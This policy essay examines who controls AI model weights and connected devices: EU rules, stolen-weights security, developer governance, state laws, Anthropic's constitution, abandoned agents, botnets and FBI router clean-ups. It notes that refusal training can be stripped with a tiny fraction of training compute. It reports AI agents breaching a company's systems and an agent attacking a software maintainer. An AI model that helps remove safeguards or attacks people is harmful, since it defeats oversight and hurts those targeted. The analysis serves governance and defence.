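When the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models that count as having systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for those that don't. The model in the example is in the lower category, so the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, a sixtieth of the threshold based on its actual compute. A company that used 10²³ FLOP to modify it would be a provider only because it didn't know the original figure. This could happen with open models in particular, since their developers often don't have to give documentation to companies that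 build on them.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it added. Its duties are much heavier if the original model had systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the new version does too. The modifier must notify the Commission, assess the risks and reduce them. If a customer adapts a model through the developer's hosted service, control of the weights may be an important factor under the guidelines in deciding who made the change.

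The one-third compute threshold could miss changes that remove a model's safeguards. Glarou and Jaggi trained their billion-parameter model on about 20 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Restoring the missing knowledge took 2.1 million tokens, about 0.01% of that total, and about the same share of the computing power. Their model was too small for these rules, but the proportion suggests that someone could remove a model's protection and stay thousands of times below the threshold. The European Commission could still argue that such a change significantly altered the model's systemic risk, because the threshold is only indicative. But the Commission's *General FAQ* presents it as the test and reassures companies that most alterations fall below it.

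The guidelines leave another gap. A developer can clearly exclude distribution and use of its model in the EU. If a European firm builds the model into a product anyway, the firm counts as the provider of the whole model, not only of its own changes. The developer may be the only one who knows how it trained the model, and a small firm may have no way to make it share that information.

These rules do not appear to have changed since 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is dated 18 July 2025. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

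### Stolen weights

A stolen model has the disadvantages of both closed and open models. The thief can run and alter it without supervision, as with open weights, but outside researchers still can't study it. The victim may not even know that a copy exists. Yampolskiy, in *Unownability of AI*, points out that once a thief has altered a model, its developer may struggle to prove ownership.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, gave developers and governments a common scale for this problem. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop. The budgets below are RAND's rough guide to the size of each operation.

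| Level | Attackers it should stop | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

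Developers mostly describe their security in their own terms, which makes comparison difficult. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had adopted a standard meant to stop most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company, so it falls short of RAND's SL4 and, on insiders, of SL3. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended RAND's levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, which is different from claiming to have reached them. No leading developer appears to claim SL5.

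Two incidents in October 2026 tested developers' security, though neither was reported to have given anyone access to model weights. On 9 October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to TechSpot, OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

In the other incident, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, eSecurity Planet reported that month. The agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking Anthropic's rules for security researchers. Cathedral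 replied that it had followed research standards.

In both cases, the company that said the weights were safe had the most to lose if they weren't. The incidents still show how attackers can get in. An insider needs no software flaw, and an intruder can get around a company's own defences through an outside supplier. A developer should limit how many people can copy the weights, and how much data can leave the servers that hold them, so that a breach of its office systems doesn't lead to the theft of the model.

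### Who governs the developer

Model weights can be stolen, but someone can also obtain them lawfully by gaining control of the developer. Two of the leading developers have unusual corporate structures that are supposed to limit what investors can do with that control.

OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, finished restructuring on 28 October 2025. Its business is now a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Built to benefit everyone*, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation's power comes mainly from its right to appoint and replace the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general reviewed the plan and obtained further conditions. On safety and security, the directors must put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests,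 and a safety committee at the Foundation can stop a release.

The OpenAI Foundation has the formal power to question the company and impose consequences, but at the time of the restructuring, almost all of its directors also sat on the company's board. A director who approves a risky release for the company can hardly judge it independently for the Foundation. It helps that Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, sat only on the Foundation's board. Adding more directors who sit only on that board would improve accountability more than increasing the Foundation's shareholding.

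Anthropic relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the directors, eventually a majority. They also get notice of actions that could significantly alter the company, but notice alone doesn't let them block those actions. A large enough majority of the ordinary shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Someone who bought nearly all of Anthropic's shares might therefore be able to remove the safeguard meant to restrain them.

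Anthropic's trust has an advantage over OpenAI's arrangement because its trustees are separate from the directors they choose. Both structures would probably work better against gradual pressure from investors than against an outright purchase or a government order. In June 2026, the trustees had no power to keep Fable 5 running.

Neither company's published safety policy would bind a buyer for long. These policies are mostly promises a company makes about its own conduct, which it can revise. Someone who buys the company's shares gets both the policy and the power to rewrite it, while someone who buys only the weights gets no policy unless the sale contract includes one. A seller who wants the promises to last could write them into that contract and give an outside body the right to enforce them.

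### California's and New York's laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns part of these voluntary policies into law. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft. If they change the framework significantly, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

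The law therefore wouldn't stop a new owner from weakening the framework, but the owner would have to do so in public. The outcome is less clear if a developer sells a model without selling the company. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or started to, so a buyer that only runs a finished model or makes small changes to it arguably falls outside the definition. The seller's duties wouldn't help much either once the seller no longer controls the model.

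SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but unauthorised access to weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If someone stole a developer's best model, the developer would apparently not have to report the theft under that heading until someone was hurt. That is too late, because the authorities could help most before the thief used the model.

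New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets similar duties for large developers but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The Paypers reported in November that registration had opened.

Under the bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025, anyone who received all of a developer's intellectual property rights in a model would take on the developer's duties. Amendments in 2026 brought much of the act into line with California's, so a buyer should check how the final text treats a transfer. Such a rule fills an obvious gap in SB 53, but a seller might avoid it by keeping some minor right in the model.

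The amended act also requires large developers to file a statement with a new state office, including information about who owns them. This makes New York more likely than California to notice a change of owner. But neither law lets a regulator block a sale because the buyer is incompetent or can't pay for harm.

### What Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to do

Developers can also try to train a model not to serve the wrong holder. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its general-access Claude models. Under this constitution, Claude should generally prioritize safety when aims conflict, meaning that it should not undermine appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's official decision-making has the final say over that oversight. The constitution gives Anthropic this role because current laws and norms make the company responsible for Claude, not because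 of any special wisdom at Anthropic.

The constitution says that if Claude gets strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, or is training it without authorisation, it should stop helping and become "safely passive". The same applies if Anthropic's official processes engage in extreme misconduct. Even then, Claude should not deceive or sabotage the people in control, copy itself elsewhere, or resist being retrained or shut down.

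A model that wrongly decides it is in the wrong hands merely stops working, which limits the damage from the mistake. But an attacker who convinced Claude that someone had stolen it could still shut down a service that people need. The opposite error is probably easier to cause, because a thief can give a model false information about who is running it, and the model may have no way to check.

Even if the model judged correctly, a thief with the weights could retrain it. The constitution tells Claude not to resist retraining, and the evidence on open models suggests that a determined thief could remove its training to refuse. A thief who didn't retrain it might be stuck with an uncooperative model, so the instruction to refuse may still have some value.

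Anthropic has a good reason not to build models that resist retraining whenever they distrust their holders. Such a model could also resist its rightful developer, and current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values that someone needs to correct. Accepting that a stolen model can be misused is safer than building one that nobody can correct.

Someone who lawfully bought Anthropic would control its official processes, so the instructions about theft wouldn't apply. Claude would have grounds to stop cooperating only if the new owner's conduct was extreme, and the owner could change the constitution before training the next version. Like a signature check on a software update, the constitution offers some protection against an unauthorised holder but very little against an authorised one who is careless.

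### Agents that outlast their owners

An AI agent, which uses a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, can keep running after its owner has lost interest, closed the business or died. Good evidence on how often this happens is scarce. The closest well-documented case involves the OpenClaw agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, although that agent did have an operator, whom nobody could identify at first.

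An abandoned agent that relies on a hosted model stops when the bill goes unpaid or the developer closes the account. One that runs an open model on an office computer could continue until the machine fails or someone unplugs it, and no developer could switch it off remotely. The agent might still have working passwords to email accounts, shops or code repositories.

The EU has taken a step towards making agents' owners easier to find. Under guidelines the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts, according to Mayer Brown. The company that provides the agent must design it to do so. This would have helped the matplotlib maintainer if the operator had used an agent that complied. Disclosure helps less when the company the agent names has since dissolved.

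An owner can prevent most of this by giving the agent passwords and a spending allowance that expire every month unless a person renews them. If nobody does, the agent loses its access to other systems even though the model keeps running. If people depend on the agent, as when it orders medicine for a care home, the owner should also have a named deputy who gets a warning before the permissions expire. Websites and banks could require expiry dates for any account an agent uses, which would protect people from owners who never thought to set them.

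## Noticing that control has passed and getting it back

Permissions that expire can stop an abandoned agent even if nobody notices that its owner has gone. In most systems permissions don't expire, so someone has to notice the new controller before anyone can take control back.

### Signs of a new controller

Even criminals can fail to notice that an outsider has gained access to their system. In January 2026, Krebs on Security (2026) published part of a screenshot from the control panel of BADBOX 2.0, a network of millions of infected TV boxes and other household devices. The panel listed seven authorised users, six of whom had addresses at the same Chinese email service. The seventh, "ABCD", reportedly belonged to a member of a rival criminal group who had found a way to add an account. Anyone who read the list could have seen it. The claim about ABCD comes from one source, although some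 of the other addresses led to companies connected with BADBOX 2.0.

Other signs appear in records that few people check. The plugin backdoor that WordPress.org stopped in July 2026 came through the account of Nicolas Jonas, who develops Advanced Responsive Video Embedder. Jonas wrote in a support thread that his GitHub account showed activity from the United Arab Emirates, though he is from Germany. In an attack on another project, Datadog Security Labs found that the intruder had submitted several changes under the placeholder name "Your Name".

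Users, platforms and regulators see different signs:

| Sign | User | Platform | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| New account or key | Only on the user's own system | Yes, for accounts it manages | Only if someone reports it |
| Altered ownership record | On product pages and public domain records | Yes, unless the seller hands over the account too | In company registers and official filings |
| New permissions | If the software has to ask | Yes | Rarely |
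| Unexplained network destination | By monitoring traffic | By examining the code | From researchers, victims or seized servers |
| Login from an unusual place | Rarely | Yes | Usually only by asking the platform |
| Silence from the maintainer | From unanswered messages | From missing releases and returned emails | From missed legal reports |

Most of these signs usually have innocent explanations. The FBI's *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity* (2025) lists unexplained internet traffic and unfamiliar app stores as possible signs of BADBOX 2.0, but warns that one indicator alone proves nothing. A combination of signs is more useful. Essential Plugin, for example, had a new account, new author names in its files and release notes that didn't match its code. A platform could send any release with that combination to a human reviewer.

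A platform sees much less of what happens outside its own directory. WordPress.org's review wouldn't have caught the backdoor that ShapedPlugin's paying customers received, because those updates came from the company's own servers. WordPress.org's problem reports could also help an attacker. When it blocks a release, it emails everyone who can publish the plugin and identifies the suspicious file and line, according to *Automated Security Review*. This warns an honest developer whose account someone has stolen, but it also shows a dishonest owner what to disguise next time.

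### Eight months and two hours

Essential Plugin's backdoor went unnoticed for about eight months, while Wordfence (2026) detected the one in Jonas's plugin in less than two hours. Wordfence says the malicious code appeared at 8:42 a.m. Eastern time on 28 July and that its AI scanner, PRISM, flagged it at 10:33. By 10:43 the company had confirmed that the backdoor worked.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the two cases differ. The backdoor in Jonas's plugin let anyone who sent a particular code log in as an administrator, which is hard to explain innocently. Essential Plugin's backdoor looked like part of an old statistics module and did no visible harm until the buyer activated it.

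Both times are also counted from when the malicious code appeared rather than from when control passed. Essential Plugin's new account dates from May 2025, almost eleven months before anyone caught the buyer. Nobody has established when the thief got into Jonas's account, so that takeover may also have lasted much longer than two hours.

Wordfence was also describing its own product, in a post where it mentions that paying customers got a protective rule 30 days before other users. The detection seems genuine, since WordPress.org closed the plugin and Jonas thanked the company. But the post gives no figures for how many backdoors PRISM has missed or how often it raises false alarms. A fairer test would hide a variant of Essential Plugin's backdoor among several hundred harmless releases and see whether the scanner found it.

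Other attacks in 2026 took longer to detect. HostingAdvice describes one in which a paid plugin with more than 800,000 installations sent out a malicious update for six hours before anyone noticed. WordPress.org's delay on new releases may have spared Jonas's users something similar, but Rafaela cautions that one case can't prove it, since WordPress.org might have acted quickly even without the delay.

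### Recovery in five steps

1. **Stop further updates.** The platform or maker should close the whole channel, because blocking one bad version may not be enough. Wordfence later listed a second backdoored version of Jonas's plugin. A closed channel can't deliver repairs either, so this step should be short.

2. **Revoke the intruder's authority.** This includes anything the intruder created with it. Jonas suspected that someone had stolen a login token from his computer. The intruder had also set up an automatic connection on his GitHub account that seemed to put the malware back, and Jonas saw another attempt after he knew about the attack. He moved to a new system because he no longer trusted the old one. People should change passwords from a clean computer, since malware on the old one could steal the new passwords too.

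3. **Remove what the intruder installed.** WordPress.org's forced update left Essential Plugin's malware in sites' configuration files. That malware found its server through a record on the Ethereum blockchain, so the buyer could have moved it whenever someone seized a domain. Austin Ginder, who investigated the attack, compared one site's backups and narrowed the infection to a period of less than seven hours, as he explains on anchor.host. This also told him which backups were clean. An intruder may have added administrator accounts as well, and Gridinsoft's *BdThemes Plugins Installed Backdoors Through a Poisoned API* advises checking for them from outside WordPress, because its own list of users may not be reliable.

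4. **Tell users.** The notice should name the affected versions and dates, explain how to check for damage and state plainly what the official update does not repair. Wordfence told everyone to uninstall Jonas's plugin. He objected that the bad version had never reached users automatically, and Wordfence replied that some might have installed it by hand. Separate advice for people with and without the bad version would have met both concerns. If users can protect themselves at once, a short warning should go out during the first step.

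5. **Name a new accountable holder.** Users need to know who will maintain the system and which body can question that person. This may be the previous holder, as with Jonas, who got his account back and released a clean version. Essential Plugin had nobody suitable, and WordPress.org closed its plugins permanently. Ginder made cleaned versions of ten of them for his customers' sites and published them, but that doesn't commit him to fixing the next flaw.

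### BADBOX 2.0 and makers who can't be trusted

Revoking an intruder's authority can leave a huge number of devices unrepaired. Some BADBOX 2.0 devices had malware before anyone bought them, and others picked it up from apps required during set-up. BADBOX 2.0's operators used the devices for advertising fraud and sold access to their owners' internet connections, so that other criminals' traffic seemed to come from ordinary homes.

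In March 2025, the security company HUMAN and its partners redirected several of the domain names that infected devices contacted for instructions. HUMAN's *Satori Perspectives* (2025) reports that nearly 500,000 devices, almost half the number it then estimated were infected, were contacting harmless servers as a result. The operators could no longer command those devices, but the backdoors were still on them. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that took part, in effect took over a control point. Someone has to keep the domains registered, because a criminal who acquired them could take control of the devices again.

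The known size of the BADBOX network has kept growing. HUMAN found 74,000 devices in the original version, which German police disrupted in December 2024, and at least a million in BADBOX 2.0 by March 2025 (The Record, *Off-brand IoT devices are still vulnerable to BadBox botnet, FBI says*). When Google sued the unidentified operators in July 2025, it put the number above 10 million. Some of the increase may reflect better counting. In November 2026, HUMAN announced that it had disrupted BADBOX 3.0, which reused parts of both earlier versions (Zorz, 2026, *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet*).

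Sometimes the manufacturer causes the loss of control. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes with high confidence that the manufacturer Videostrong deliberately put a backdoor in more than 1.3 million set-top boxes and sold criminals access to it. *A hidden backdoor put 1.3 million set-top boxes to work for criminals* (Arntz, 2026) explains that the boxes passed Google's security tests because they loaded the malicious code only after they were first switched on. If someone deletes the backdoor, it reinstalls itself after a restart.

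Google and its partners took down the servers, and Google banned Videostrong from making certified devices. Neither step cleans the boxes. Arntz suggests asking the seller or manufacturer for clean software or a replacement, but if Google is right about Videostrong, owners shouldn't trust its software. The shop that sold the box is a better choice, because owners can find it and it may have to give a refund.

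When no responsible holder is left, someone has to take over the devices or retire them. A successor would need a way to install trustworthy software and someone to pay for years of updates. That may be worthwhile for expensive robots, but a cheap TV box is usually better unplugged. Internet providers could help by telling customers about suspicious traffic, and regulators could make retailers take the boxes back. Google hasn't published a complete list of affected models, so many owners can't tell whether they have one.

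### Court-authorised router clean-ups

American authorities have gone further by sending commands directly to hijacked routers. In December 2023, the FBI applied for a warrant against the KV Botnet, a network of home and small-office routers that hackers working for the Chinese government used to hide attacks on American infrastructure. Most of the routers were old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer got security updates.

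The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* sets out the legal basis for deleting malware from infected routers. The rule lets one judge authorise remote searches when someone has damaged computers in at least five federal court districts. The FBI had found hundreds of infected routers through companies' tips, victims' reports and the botnet's own data. It treated the malware as evidence and the routers as tools of a crime, so deleting the malware legally counted as a seizure.

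The FBI planned to find the infected routers by sending a command that only they would answer. Agents would then order the routers to delete the malware and change some settings to make reinfection harder. The FBI had tested the deletion on every Cisco and Netgear model it had found in the botnet. Owners could reverse the changes, and the warrant didn't allow the FBI to copy the contents of their communications.

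The hackers reacted within days. Lumen's *KV-botnet* reports that between 8 and 11 December they contacted 3,045 devices, including about a third of all the Netgear ProSAFE firewalls on the internet. Of these, 630 had contact with the hackers' server on more than one day, which Lumen counts as a reinfection rate of 20.69%. The figure covers devices worldwide, so it isn't the share of FBI-cleaned routers that became infected again. Lumen, which runs a large internet network, blocked traffic to the hackers' servers. By early 2024 it judged the main part of the botnet inactive, although another part was still running with fewer than half its former devices.

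In November 2024, SC Media's *Dismantled Volt Typhoon botnet’s restoration underway* reported that the hackers were rebuilding the botnet. In little more than a month, they had broken into nearly 30% of the online routers of one Cisco type, mostly in Asia. Restarting a router removes this malware but not the flaw that let it in, so an unsupported router stays vulnerable until its owner replaces it.

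The most recent large router operation, Masquerade, took place in April 2026. Russian military intelligence had changed settings on TP-Link routers to redirect their traffic and steal passwords. The Justice Department announced that, on routers in more than 23 states, the FBI had restored the settings and blocked the original way in. In November, the authorities removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers (Phillips, 2026, *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks, seizes web domains*).

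### The objection about consent

In Operation Masquerade, the FBI changed thousands of privately owned routers without telling the owners first, as iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reports. The owners had done nothing wrong and were not in court to object, and a mistake could have cut off someone's internet connection. A government that gets used to repairing people's devices may want to change them for less urgent reasons.

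The FBI answers that courts have long allowed searches of innocent people's property. Its affidavit cites a 1978 Supreme Court case about a police search of a student newspaper, but that case was about looking for evidence, not changing a router's settings. The practical argument is stronger. Foreign spies already control the router without the owner's consent and are using it against other people. Asking thousands of owners first would take weeks and warn the hackers, who could change their malware or destroy evidence.

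This justifies a narrow power to remove the malware and block its return, but not a general power to improve people's devices. The KV warrant was fairly narrow. It applied only to infected routers and left other malware alone, and the FBI asked for permission to repeat the commands for only 14 days. But clean-ups can last much longer. The government applied for a ninth warrant to remove PlugX, another malicious program, according to the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*.

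Notice to owners is the weakest safeguard. In the KV case, the FBI asked to delay notifying owners for up to 60 days. It then planned to post public notices and ask internet providers to contact their customers, some of whom would presumably miss the message. A judge reviews the plan beforehand, but owners also need someone to check the results. The FBI should have to report how many routers it changed, how many stopped working and how many were infected again a month later. The court could then refuse to renew a warrant that was doing little good.

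### A hand-over drill

A maker can find out whether its own recovery plan works by rehearsing it. The drill should simulate the loss of one person who can sign updates, one supplier and the whole company. Each time, someone outside the company measures three things:

- **Time to notice:** from the change of control until someone responsible recognises it.
- **Time to revoke:** from then until the old holder can no longer send anything to the devices.
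- **Share restored:** the proportion of devices that run clean software, reject the old holder and accept a test update from the new one.

The company fails if it misses any limit, or if it has to ask the missing person or supplier for help.

Suppose the maker of the 40,000 household robots tests 400 of them in the homes of staff and volunteers. It chooses the 400 to match the whole fleet, so 370 connect to the internet and 30 take updates from a memory stick. Of the 400, 210 have the speech module that updates itself. The company has also given spare keys to outside organisations and put its code in escrow.

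The 37,000 connected robots each check for updates once a day, at evenly spread times, so a malicious update would reach about 1,540 of them every hour. The company allows four hours to notice an attack and four more to revoke access. If both steps took the full four hours, about 12,300 robots would install the update, so the company may want stricter limits later. The limits for a closure are longer because a closure is less urgent than an attack.

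In the first test, an engineer gives the testers access to her account and stops answering calls. The testers use the account to send the 400 robots an update that changes only a version number. In the second test, the supplier sends a similar update. In the third, all the company's staff stay away while outsiders try to take over.

| Simulated loss | Time to notice | Time to revoke | Share restored | Result |
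|---|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 3 hours (limit 4) | 2 hours (limit 4) | 364 of 400, or 91%, in 7 days (minimum 95%) | Fail |
| Speech supplier | 52 hours (limit 4) | 26 hours (limit 4) | 206 of 210, or 98%, in 7 days (minimum 95%) | Fail |
| Whole company | 2 days (limit 7) | 10 days (limit 14) | 0 of 400 in 30 days (minimum 95%) | Fail |

In the first test the company reacted quickly, but none of the 30 offline robots got the replacement key. It could post memory sticks to all 3,000 households with offline robots, which would cost $24,000 at $8 each. If 24 of the 30 test households used theirs, the share restored would rise to 388 of 400, or 97%, and the company would pass.

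More seriously, the supplier test showed that nobody was watching the module's updates, and that the only way to cut off the supplier was an update that took a day to reach every robot. In a real attack, all 21,000 robots with the module would have been infected long before anyone noticed. This is a good reason to move the supplier's code to the company's own channel.

In the last test, the outside keyholders authorised a successor in time, but the build instructions in escrow were out of date and the successor couldn't produce a working update. The company can correct the instructions and repeat the test while the people who know how to build the software still work there.

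Volunteers probably respond faster than ordinary households, and staff may be more alert if they expect a drill. The company should therefore keep the date secret from the people it is testing and assume that a real recovery would go worse. Its directors and insurer should get the results, including the failures, so that somebody can ask why a problem is still there the following year.
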